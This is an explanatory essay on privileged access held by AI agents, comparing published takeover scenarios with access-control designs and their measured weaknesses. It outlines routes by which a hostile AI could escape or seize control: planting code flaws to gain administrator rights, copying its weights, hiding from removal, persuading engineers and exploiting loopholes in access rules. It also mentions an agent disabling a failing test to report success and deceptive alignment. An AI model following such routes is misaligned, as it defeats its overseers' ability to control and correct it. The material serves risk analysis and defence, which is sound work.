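# Privileged access held by deployed AI agents, and whether an AI takeover would still need hacking ability

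## What privileged access is and what takeover scenarios assume

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps. Organizations now use agents to write and release software, run computing infrastructure and respond to security alerts. This work requires credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of the right to act. Some credentials carry privileged access, the right to change systems, permissions or data that many others depend on, as a human system administrator can. In May 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and five other agencies issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). They described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments and listed privilege escalation, in which an account ends up with more rights than anyone intended, among the risks.

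Accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems take power from humanity, often involve the AI breaking into computers. An intruder who wants a company's cloud account (the rented servers, storage and networks the company runs on) has to find a way in, such as a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. An AI agent that administers the account already has access. How much hacking ability would a hostile AI still need if enough organizations had already made its copies administrators?

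The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, gives three conditions for "loss of control", a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do so. An AI with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The question here is how far deployment with broad access can make up for limited capabilities.

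### How an agent gets its access

Computer systems separate authentication, checking that someone is who they claim to be, from authorization, deciding what they may access. A hotel manager does the same when she checks a new housekeeper's identity papers and then decides which doors the housekeeper's key card will open. For AI agents, both steps still raise open questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public for help with a list of them.

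Many credentials that agents use work for anyone who has them. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post about agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that a static API key (a string of characters that one program sends to use another's services) does not prove the sender's identity. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

There are three main ways for an agent to come by its access:

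- **Its own account.** The agent has an identifier, credentials and rights of its own, as the housekeeper has her own card. Fisher and Galluzzo favor this arrangement, with the account tied to the person or system that operates the agent, because it keeps someone accountable for what the agent does.
- **A user's permissions.** People hand agents their own passwords, which Fisher and Galluzzo call a common pattern, or run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. The agent then inherits whatever the user may do and can pass for the user. This is the manager's card in the housekeeper's pocket. A tidier version exists, in which the user delegates part of their rights through a token made for the purpose.
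- **A token it finds.** Someone has left a master card in a drawer. Even an agent with strictly limited authorization, Fisher and Galluzzo warn, may come across orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody looks after them, and use them to raise its own privileges.

An agent that copies a token out of a log file gains access that nobody granted. This takes almost no skill, but it counts as offensive capability if that term means the ability to gain or extend such access. The line between insider and intruder is therefore less sharp than the cloud example suggests. An agent can also ask its user for access. Some tool protocols let it request more input in the middle of a task, and Fisher and Galluzzo note that it could ask for a password.

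### What limits the access

Security engineers start from least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, a hotel housekeeper might have a key card that opens only the linen store and the guest rooms on her floor. The card gives her scoped access, which means access limited to named resources. In a computer system, scoped access is also limited to named actions, such as reading a file but not deleting it.

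How long access lasts is independent of its scope. If a worker's key card opens the same doors day and night until somebody remembers to cancel it, she has standing access, which can last for years even if the card opens only a few doors. With what engineers call just-in-time access, the desk encodes the card at the start of each shift and it expires at the end. Any card can be limited this way, including a master card that expires in ten minutes.

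Segmentation means dividing computer systems so that access to one part gives no access to another. Similarly, if a hotel's accounts office has its own lock system, a thief with a stolen housekeeping card can't reach the safe there, whatever mistakes the front desk made when encoding the card.

Privileged access includes the power to grant access, so whoever holds it can give themselves any other access they need. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that an AI that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges. The paper distinguishes affordances, the resources and openings an AI system has for affecting the world, from permissions, its authorizations to use them. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site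 and read the posts but lack permission to publish. A system needs both the affordance and the permission to act, so withholding either is enough to stop it.

These practices are old and well understood, but organizations often fail to follow them. Broad role-based rights remain a problem, according to Fisher and Galluzzo, and just-in-time access is far from universal. Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. A housekeeper's round is the same every day, so the manager can work out in advance which doors she needs, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. An agent told to repair a failing website might need the database, the network settings, or neither. Its operator can grant wide access beforehand, which is much more convenient, or interrupt the work each time the agent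 needs another permission.

### Four levels of authority

An agent's access is separate from how much it may do without asking for approval. Most deployments fit one of four levels of autonomy. Suppose an alert comes in because a company server is sending data to an unknown address.

| Authority level | What the agent does about the alert |
|---|---|
| Observe | Reads the logs and reports what happened |
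| Recommend | Proposes disconnecting the server, which a person then does |
| Act after approval | Disconnects the server once a person agrees |
| Act without approval | Disconnects the server, and people can read about it afterwards |

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. These correspond only loosely to the four levels. At the "observer" level, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch while the agent does everything else. At the "approver" level, the agent stops only for failures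 and for actions that carry high risk or need consent, so it does much of its work without approval.

The level applies to each action rather than to the agent, since the same agent may restart servers freely but need a signature to delete one. Singapore's government takes this approach in its guidance for companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes "significant checkpoints" at which a human must approve.

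A deployment that claims one of the lower levels can still carry risk. An agent that may only observe can still read a great deal, and in security work the data is sensitive enough that Booth and colleagues treat access to it as an elevated risk. Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people must click "allow" dozens of times a day, because they stop reading the requests. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this with a known attack in which criminals send login prompts to an employee until he accepts one to make them stop.

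### What a takeover would require

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes the logistics of a takeover without assuming an AI vastly smarter than people. The older argument, which Karnofsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the AI "cognitive superpowers", including the ability to hack into software across the world. Karnofsky instead supposes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and calculates how many copies could run. If training the system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could afterwards run 10¹⁶ seconds of work, which is about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. He stipulates that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other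 essays.

People can stop such a population by switching off its servers. Karnofsky's appendix is mostly about how the AIs might get around this. The essay suggests five requirements, though he does not number them, and for most he describes several ways the AIs could meet them.

| What the AI must obtain | Granted | Bought | Persuaded | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run on | Companies run huge numbers of copies | Rented servers, paid for from the AI's earnings | Human allies rent servers for it | A lone AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself |
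| Reach into many organizations | Businesses use AI throughout the economy, including in high-level decisions | None given | Threats win over chief executives and political leaders | Infiltration of computer systems worldwide |
| Influence over physical infrastructure | AI already operates cars, robots or military drones | Factories and equipment | A government strikes a deal | Back doors in newly built robots |
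| Persistence (continuing to run undetected or out of reach) | None given | Property and servers of its own | Allies hold the property in their own names | Security holes let it fake normal work on a company's servers |
| Resistance to removal | Drones it already operates defend a site | Weapons it develops and builds | Allies and threats make people hesitate to attack | Control over other people's equipment |

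In Karnofsky's essay, the less access people grant an AI, the more hacking it has to do. In the main version of his scenario, people hand over most of the access that matters because deploying AI widely is profitable. In a second version, people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, so a single AI must hack enough servers to make a few copies of itself before it can recruit allies and rent more servers. In that version, Karnofsky worries about any AI that can find enough security holes to get free.

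Persistence is an exception to this pattern, because no company gives an AI the right to keep running after the company wants it shut down. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI keeps running by exploiting flaws in its operator's servers, or by moving to an "AI headquarters" that officially belongs to human allies. Administrator rights might provide part of what the AI needs, since an administrator can open new accounts and may control the monitoring. But that depends on which rights the agent has and who can revoke them.

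Other published scenarios have the same requirements. Stix and colleagues assessed 40 accounts of loss of control and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. In one of the two set in critical infrastructure, an AI locks the human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline and the AI resists removal, but people slowly recover. An administrator with valid credentials can lock out other administrators, while an outsider would have to break in first.

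These scenarios are useful as a list of what an AI would have to get hold of, which we can compare with the access that agents actually have. They are not evidence that a takeover would work. Karnofsky calls his appendix "necessarily speculative" and offers its routes as examples.

### Error, hijacking and aims of its own

Agents already do damage with legitimate access, and discussion of these incidents tends to run three different things together.

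An agent can misuse its access by mistake. Stix and colleagues cite an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They also cite OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before taking irreversible steps like this.

An outsider can also hijack an agent, usually through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent reads them while working and carries them out with its own permissions. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its permissions a confused deputy.

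The agent can also pursue aims of its own, which its operators did not give it and would not accept. This is called misalignment, though the term is usually defined more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a system as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, and one of its examples is an early chatbot that occasionally produced threats nobody intended. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates outside attacks and planted backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model does harm. It includes in that risk both specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task and missing its purpose) and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Real incidents can therefore be hard to classify. An agent that switches off a failing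 test so that it can report success has done more than make a mistake, but it may have no aim beyond the task.

A takeover requires an agent with aims of its own that tries to keep the control it has gained. An agent that errs has no reason to hide the error or repeat it elsewhere, and an agent under an outsider's control serves a human attacker. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions", with no misalignment behind them, could also trigger a loss of control, and might do so even if researchers solved alignment. They may well be right, but loss of control is broader than takeover because it includes any situation that people cannot bring back under control.

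Errors and hijackings are still good evidence about access, because a permission works the same way whatever the motive for using it. If an agent deletes a production database by mistake, its credentials allowed the deletion and no safeguard stopped it, so an agent with the same access and safeguards could have done it deliberately. Such incidents are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would catch a hostile agent in time, since an agent acting by mistake isn't trying to hide what it does.

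## The view that access will be given and need not be seized

In Karnofsky's main scenario, businesses give AI most of its reach because deploying it is profitable. Duncan Sabien expands that step into a full argument in *Takeover Not Required* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants the world to stop making AI more powerful before it becomes too powerful to control.

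Sabien is writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outstrips humans in all intellectual capacities. He expects such systems to end up in control of important parts of the economy without any hostile act: "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". Optimists reply that people would keep AI out of crucial systems, or supervise it closely, or remove it when it misbehaved. He agrees that people could do all of this, but he sees no reason to expect it unless they make an unusual effort. His argument goes roughly as follows:

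1. People connect AI systems to whatever tools and data make them more useful.
2. The most capable system is useful for the most tasks, so people connect it the most widely.
3. Organizations that insist on understanding what their AI does before they act on it lose out to those that don't.
4. People depend more on each new generation of AI, so giving it up costs more than giving up the last one would have.
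5. A large-scale shutdown would need broad agreement, which people are unlikely to reach in time.

If all this is right, a system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably never have to break in, because it will already be running much of the economy when it becomes a threat, and people will fail to remove it.

### What gets connected, and where first

AI safety researchers used to argue about how tightly developers would confine a dangerous system. Some pictured a computer with no network connection and a single text channel to trusted staff. Sabien recalls that they at least assumed nobody would give a model unrestricted access to the open internet. By the time he wrote, in March 2025, the leading companies routinely let models write and run code with little oversight, and customers were rushing to connect the models to every tool and database they had. They gave models this access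 because it was useful. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. People soon come to expect such savings, and then design new systems on the assumption that AI will be available.

Organizations clearly connect AI to their systems, but it is harder to show that they connect it to everything. An AI that saves energy on cooling needs temperature readings and the cooling controls, but not payroll records. Organizations give an AI the access its task requires because that makes it useful. Wider access needs another cause, such as an operator who grants extra rights to save trouble or an agent that accumulates many tasks.

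It is also doubtful that the most capable system will be the most widely connected. Sabien says that people use the best AI they can find "or afford", and the best one may be too expensive for most work. A new system is also used first inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, covers this period of internal deployment, when a company may use a model for valuable work such as automating its own AI research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that such use can already put the public at risk, for instance if employees misuse the model or somebody steals it. A system may therefore first become dangerous while its developer is still its only user.

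In *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) describes how a takeover might happen. Human-level AI already works throughout society when one lab trains a considerably better system that beats the best humans at almost every computer task. The lab's researchers have it write their code. It adds tens of thousands of lines a day, so people will struggle to find a subtle flaw if it plants one. AI reviewers may miss the flaw too, because inputs that make one model misbehave can also work on unrelated models. The system uses the flaw to expand its permissions to administrator access. It could then corrupt its successor's training data, copy its own weights to other servers, or alter the AIs the lab's customers already use, perhaps by adding a hidden prompt.

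The attack on customers' AIs matters most here. Those customers granted access to an older model that they had reason to trust, and whoever controls the lab's servers controls that model. A new system could therefore gain wide access without any customer choosing to install it. But Ngo assumes that the system hacks as well as the best humans, and he worries that it will expand its permissions illegitimately. In his scenario, people give the system its initial access, and it then hacks its way to a much wider set of permissions, most of which people had already granted to other AIs.

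### The argument from competition

Sabien illustrates the pressure to remove human supervision with two investment firms that use equally powerful AIs to guide their day trading. The first firm has a team that analyzes every recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain its recommendations, then studies the code and runs simulations if the explanation falls short. The second firm follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

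An invented example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose the second firm makes 1,000 trades a day and the first makes 50, at an average profit of $100 a trade, and that one trade in 100,000 is a disaster that the first firm's team would have caught. The second firm has a disaster about every 100 days. In that time it earns $10 million, while the first firm earns $500,000. Checking every trade pays only if a disaster costs the firm more than $9.5 million.

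The threshold depends on how much a disaster would cost the firm, which strengthens Sabien's case. A firm bears its own trading losses, so it has a reason to guard against them. A takeover would harm everyone, but the firm's accounts would reflect very little of that risk beforehand. Firms could therefore gain a competitive advantage by dropping supervision even where doing so was a terrible idea for the world.

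The example is weaker evidence about other industries. Day trading depends heavily on speed, but a water company that changes its control software twice a month loses little by having an engineer read the changes first. Regulators can also remove the advantage of skipping human approval by requiring it at both firms. And although the second firm has stopped checking its AI, the AI still needs only market data and a trading account, so competitive pressure gives it more authority without widening its access. Someone would need a different reason to give it administrator rights.

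People can test the competition argument now by comparing the profits and accidents of organizations that require approvals with those of organizations that have dropped them, and by measuring how fast approvals are disappearing. Nobody can yet test Sabien's other version of the argument. He expects people to be unable to follow many of a superintelligence's plans, as a chess novice can't see why a grandmaster moved a particular piece, so insisting on understanding them would mean giving up most of the benefit. He is probably right that people won't be able to follow the plans, but an operator who doesn't understand an AI's reasons may still be able to restrict which accounts it uses, just as a novice can still see whether the grandmaster is moving the other player's pieces.

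### The cost of taking it back

Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving one hundred lives a week to saving two hundred. Sabien argues that if the hospital later proposes to remove the AI, people will see it as killing a hundred patients a week, rather than returning to a standard of care they recently found acceptable. Each improvement therefore makes it harder for a society to give up the systems it has adopted.

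This applies to giving up AI altogether. A hospital that distrusts one model can often use another, and if the replacement saves 190 patients a week, then ten more patients die each week because of the change, rather than a hundred. Sabien observes that AI is making it cheaper to switch software, since it can convert old data and help rebuild whatever depended on the old product. He uses this to explain why customers keep trading up to the best model, but it would also help them drop a model they distrust. The number of extra deaths would return to a hundred if the replacements had the same fault, or if people had reason to distrust all of them at once.

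Organizations could measure much of their dependence on AI agents today by switching the agents off for a day and seeing what stops. In 2025 Sabien thought some institutions would not immediately notice if all AI went offline, but that there were fewer such institutions than there had been two years earlier.

Whether governments would order a shutdown is much harder to test. Sabien's historical example is the death of Thomas Edison in 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The example is weak evidence, because a country that won't cut its power as a tribute might still do so to save itself.

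Sabien anticipates this, conceding that a threat motivates people more than a tribute does, but only if they believe in it. He adds that a shutdown that might kill people would attract organized opposition, and he attributes as many as 90 deaths to the New York blackout of 2003 and some 700 to the Texas power failure of 2021. The response to the 2020 pandemic is an only partly reassuring counterexample. Governments closed large parts of their economies at enormous cost to slow the disease, but by then people were visibly dying. An AI that behaved well until it no longer needed to would give governments no such evidence.

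A company can withdraw its own agents without an international agreement. Governments could also run a drill to test in advance whether an order covering many companies would work. Sabien says it is not at all clear what would happen if the president told every AI lab to shut down immediately.

### One best model and a smooth path

Sabien's conclusion is about a single system already running much of the economy. In early 2025 different models were best at different tasks, and Sabien admits that this patchwork might last forever. His only counterargument is that each major lab intends to build the one best model, and they can't all succeed. If the patchwork lasts, a takeover would require several systems to act together or one system to succeed with only its share of the access. His argument would still give a reason to expect AI throughout the economy, but not a single AI in charge of it.

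He also describes progress as smooth, with no clear line between the AI of today and superintelligence. That would give organizations time to connect each system and become dependent on it. *The Problem*, MIRI's own introduction to the subject, instead forecasts that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general AI improves like that, superintelligence could arrive before organizations such as hospitals have connected it to their systems.

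A sudden jump weakens Sabien's view less than it appears to, because an agent's credentials usually belong to its account and tools and can keep working when the operator replaces the underlying model. A company that upgrades its agent may give the new model all the access the old one had on the first day. The developer does have to release the new model first, unless the model gains access to its predecessor's connections from inside the lab, as Ngo's does.

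A commenter on *The Problem* argues that if people had three years to work on near-human systems before they were obviously superintelligent, it would be far more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely. People could use that time to learn from failures and restrict access. Sabien expects them to waste it, because at first the systems will be too weak to justify a shutdown, and later the danger will be ambiguous enough that respectable experts will call one more step safe. This might well happen, but it is a prediction about politics and doesn't follow from progress being gradual.

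No test on present systems can show what a superintelligence would do with its access. Sabien explicitly leaves aside where its harmful goals would come from and exactly how it would set up a base of its own. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's decision about whether to try becomes much more complicated. For example, a merely competent AI with administrator rights at a bank has to consider that it might fail and lose those rights.

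### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues make a similar forecast for policymakers, without relying on a single best model. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* recommends limiting an AI's affordances and permissions according to its deployment context, meaning what job it does and where. For example, an AI that transliterates archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one in the same army's targeting system. The playbook advises operators to ask whether the task needs each affordance and what else that affordance would make possible, and then to apply least privilege to the permissions. It also advises them to plan for an advanced AI that persuades poorly informed users to give it more access. Organizations can apply all this today, without first settling which capabilities or propensities are dangerous.

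The authors don't expect these limits to last indefinitely. They think economic and strategic pressure will eventually make it undesirable, or too difficult, to keep restricting the most useful systems. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", where at least one highly advanced AI has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions that a single trigger could realistically cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a pure malfunction. Years might pass without one, and people might not know in the meantime whether their safeguards were working or the AI was still gathering resources.

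The outcome could be far less severe than a takeover, such as a long regional blackout. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity, but in their forecast they count only two of them, bounded and strict loss of control, as loss of control.

| Degree | What it covers | Share of the 12 concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can contain easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion | None |
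| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, which the authors adjusted for inflation.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they give no quantitative estimate of the risk, and they cite what appeared to be an expert consensus in 2025 that AI was not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Still, they consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat, and they call every deployment in a state of vulnerability "a roll of the dice". They reason that the trigger has to occur only once.

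This is correct if the risk stays constant, but it may take a long time. At 1% a year, the odds of at least one trigger reach 50% after about 69 years. If the risk started at 1% and better safeguards halved it every year, the total would never reach 2%. Defenders of this view would answer that new capabilities and permissions keep changing the risk, so nobody should count on a steady decline. That is fair, but it leaves the size of the danger unknown.

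The words "could acquire for itself" also make the state of vulnerability much broader than Sabien's scenario. It covers both an AI that has few permissions but is very good at breaking into computers and one that is bad at hacking but has administrator rights almost everywhere. Stix and colleagues expect that in practice people may grant an AI some of its access and the AI may acquire the rest itself, but they don't estimate how much each would contribute.

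## The view that scoped and revocable access stops short of control

An AI with few permissions has to acquire any others itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep AI in that position even as it becomes much more capable. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and argue that people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

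Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They agree that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think power has to increase with them. Many people fear that it will, until nobody can control AI. For Narayanan and Kapoor, power depends on access. For example, a system that can only read a hospital's appointment calendar can't do much to the hospital, however clever it is. They would rather withhold power from AI, while people who worry about superintelligence tend to concentrate on giving it the right aims, because they doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system.

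They point out that engineers already have ways to do this. Least privilege and access controls limit what a system can reach, circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and monitoring alerts people when they need to step in. They are much less keen on having a person approve every action, because people would rubber-stamp the requests or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. This reasoning is close to Sabien's argument about the two investment firms, but the conclusion differs because an agent with narrow access can still work at full speed within its limits.

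Sabien expects people to connect AI to almost everything, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to make a system prove itself in less critical work first. They had previously compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also expect carelessness to be bad for business. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, came out ahead of other self-driving car developers, while Cruise was due to shut down in 2025 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

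This evidence doesn't transfer easily to agents' permissions. The 50 uses didn't involve agents, and when a self-driving car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market pressure has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. An agent with too much access harms nobody until it misuses that access, so before then its operator gets no warning and loses no customers.

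A more basic weakness of making agents earn their access is that an AI with aims of its own might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect developers to get better at detecting it. They may be right, but until detection improves, good behavior in minor jobs is poor evidence of what an AI would do in major ones, so limits on access have to work even on an untrustworthy agent.

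In a reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. But an AI that improved itself might get better at finding flaws in the software that enforces those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one.

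### One request, step by step

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the access of more than 20 AI agents at a major cloud provider. The agents help run networks across hundreds of data centers, and the paper's authors all work at Microsoft. Suppose a network device stops responding and an engineer asks an agent to find out why.

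The agent first has to identify itself with its own identity, so nobody should mistake its actions for the engineer's. It can't act on that identity alone, so each request also carries a token from the engineer and details of the incident that prompted it. The software then grants only what all three allow. If the engineer may reconfigure devices but the agent's role only lets it read, the agent can only read. If the agent's role covers every data center but the engineer's covers three, the agent can access only those three.

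This access is temporary. The agent works only while the engineer has an active session. The software checks that her token is still fresh, then checks the request against five layers of permissions, any of which can block it.

| Layer | What the software checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Whether the requester may use the platform | It must belong to the right security group |
| Tool | Which services it may use | It may use the network map but not the service that reaches the devices |
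| Function | Which operations it may perform | It may look up a device but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | Which values it may enter | It may not name a production environment (one that serves real customers) |
| Execution context | Whether the circumstances justify the request | It may act only during an active incident, and on 10 devices at most |

The agent can therefore look up the broken device but can't repair it. Changing a configuration requires elevated rights that expire after at most eight hours. An agent can make such a change only through a playbook, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. More than one person must approve each operation that changes a production system, and an agent can't start the approval process.

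The system logs every action with the identities of the agent and the person it acted for. Each tool's owners keep its access rules in a text file, and a reviewer must approve any change. To cut off a misbehaving agent, the owners edit the file, and the new rules take effect less than 30 seconds after the change goes through. But the median policy change took 0.8 days overall, so a team would want a faster route in an emergency. Revocation also removes only the access that people know about, so if the agent had created a second account, somebody would have to find that one too.

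### Eight months of results

Malik and colleagues report both a design and measurements from eight months of use. The agents made no unauthorized changes, and the software blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts it detected. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. With about 450 agent operations a day, that is one or two refusals a day, which engineers could easily tolerate.

The people who built the system reported these figures, and they describe no outside audit or test by attackers. The count of 47 leaves out any attempt the software missed. "Unauthorized" presumably means against the rules, so a harmful change that the rules allowed wouldn't count. Malik and colleagues also say that agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinate abilities. The results are therefore good evidence that the limits stop confused agents, but weak evidence about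 an agent that is trying to get around them.

The agents also have more access than the paper's description of them as read-only by default suggests. Where a tool's rules permit it, they can write to telemetry (the measurements that show operators how the network is doing) and to corporate and DevOps services, which include the tools teams use to build and release software. They also hand repairs to playbooks that can make changes. A hostile agent might report a fault on a healthy device and have a sound playbook restart it. But it would have to choose from about 60 procedures that people had reviewed, which is much safer than letting it run any command.

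### What the agent would still have to break

The main argument for scoped access is that if one of these agents turned against its operators, it could mislead them and perhaps cause an outage, but to control the network it would need a flaw in the authorization software, a credential that someone had left unprotected, or a person willing to help. An agent in one segment has an advantage over an outsider because it starts with a valid identity and some knowledge of the network, but it still has to break out of that segment and then into other organizations. If operators confine most agents this way, a takeover still depends on hacking ability.

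The argument doesn't cover every job. Least privilege gives little protection when an agent manages employees' accounts, since that work requires the power to grant access. A second person's approval would help only if requests were rare enough for someone to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that a misbehaving agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophe. They regard such concentration of power as the bigger problem and propose decentralizing it. Malik and colleagues admit that their rules for individual agents don't fully cover agents that pass work to one another.

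An agent might also gain access without hacking, by persuading an engineer to widen its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they say control will be easier if they are right. But an agent may not need to be better than humans, since a tactic as crude as repeated login prompts already works on employees. And an engineer who gives an agent a little more access so it can finish a job probably thinks she is acting in her own interest.

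### Who sets the limits, and what they cost

Malik and colleagues leave writing these rules to the team that owns each tool, and they list as a limitation that the teams need enough security expertise to get the rules right. The median team took 2.1 days to start using the system. That isn't much for a company like Microsoft, but a small hospital may have nobody who could do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize a similar problem in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), a reply to Derek Thompson. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems that AI-assisted cyberattacks will put at real risk. They recommend investing in these organizations' defenses rather than restricting AI models, though they admit that the US government has a poor record of doing so. They are writing about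 outside attackers, but an organization that struggles to keep intruders out probably won't write detailed rules for its agents either. Even organizations with security staff often leave access rights too broad, as Fisher and Galluzzo observed.

Narrow permissions also make agents less useful. The agents in Malik and colleagues' system need the engineer to have an active session, so they may be unavailable when something breaks after hours. Suppose an outage costs a company $5,000 a minute and it takes 20 minutes to wake an engineer. The rule then costs $100,000 for every night-time outage, and someone will eventually suggest giving the agent a permanent account. Keeping an engineer on duty overnight would be much safer and might well be cheaper, but a permanent account is easier to arrange.

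### Harmful uses of permitted actions

An agent can misuse the access it has been given even when the limits are well chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar difficulty in stopping people from misusing AI models. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because the harm lies in the rest of the attacker's plan. They conclude that training models to refuse will always be a brittle way to prevent misuse. Access rules have much the same problem, since software that checks a request to send an email can inspect the address and the attachment but not the purpose.

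Rules can also miss cases their writers would have wanted to cover. Malik and colleagues check values against text patterns, which they admit can't express every constraint. One of their sample rules blocks changes to any environment whose name starts with "prod-", so it wouldn't protect a production system named "live-2".

In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) try to learn access rules from an agent's ordinary work. They cite earlier research in which access rules cut attackers' success rate to nearly zero, but they object that people had to write those rules by hand. Nobody can list every destination a travel agent might look up. Their software records the agent during a trial period, groups similar inputs, and turns each group into a pattern that later inputs must match. It also learns the order in which the agent uses its tools. Saving data to a file and sending an email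 may both be harmless, but if the agent never did one straight after the other during the trial, the software treats that sequence as a violation.

Abaev and colleagues tested this on a research assistant and an IT support application. For each application, the software learned from 60 ordinary requests, and then they tested it on 40 new ordinary requests and 10 that broke the rules.

| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
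|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Ordinary requests wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Ordinary requests that failed because the model invented a file or proposed an irrelevant tool | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The software flagged the model's own failures as violations too, so 14 of the 80 ordinary requests ended in an alert. At that rate, a team handling 100 requests a day would have to investigate 17 or 18 alerts, and would soon be tempted to loosen the rules.

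The software caught 18 of 20 violations, which is encouraging, but some of them were easy. Abaev and colleagues' examples for the research assistant include malformed email addresses and a request for a summary covering 2028. Their examples for IT support, where the software missed two violations, are much closer to real attacks. One is a complaint about a slow computer that also tells the agent to list all the organization's users.

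The learned patterns can also allow more than they appear to. Abaev and colleagues present one meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders. As printed, it ends with an alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders. More data helps. A pattern learned from 10 requests accepted any text, while one learned from 60 was much stricter. But Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can't reliably distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones when the input is free text.

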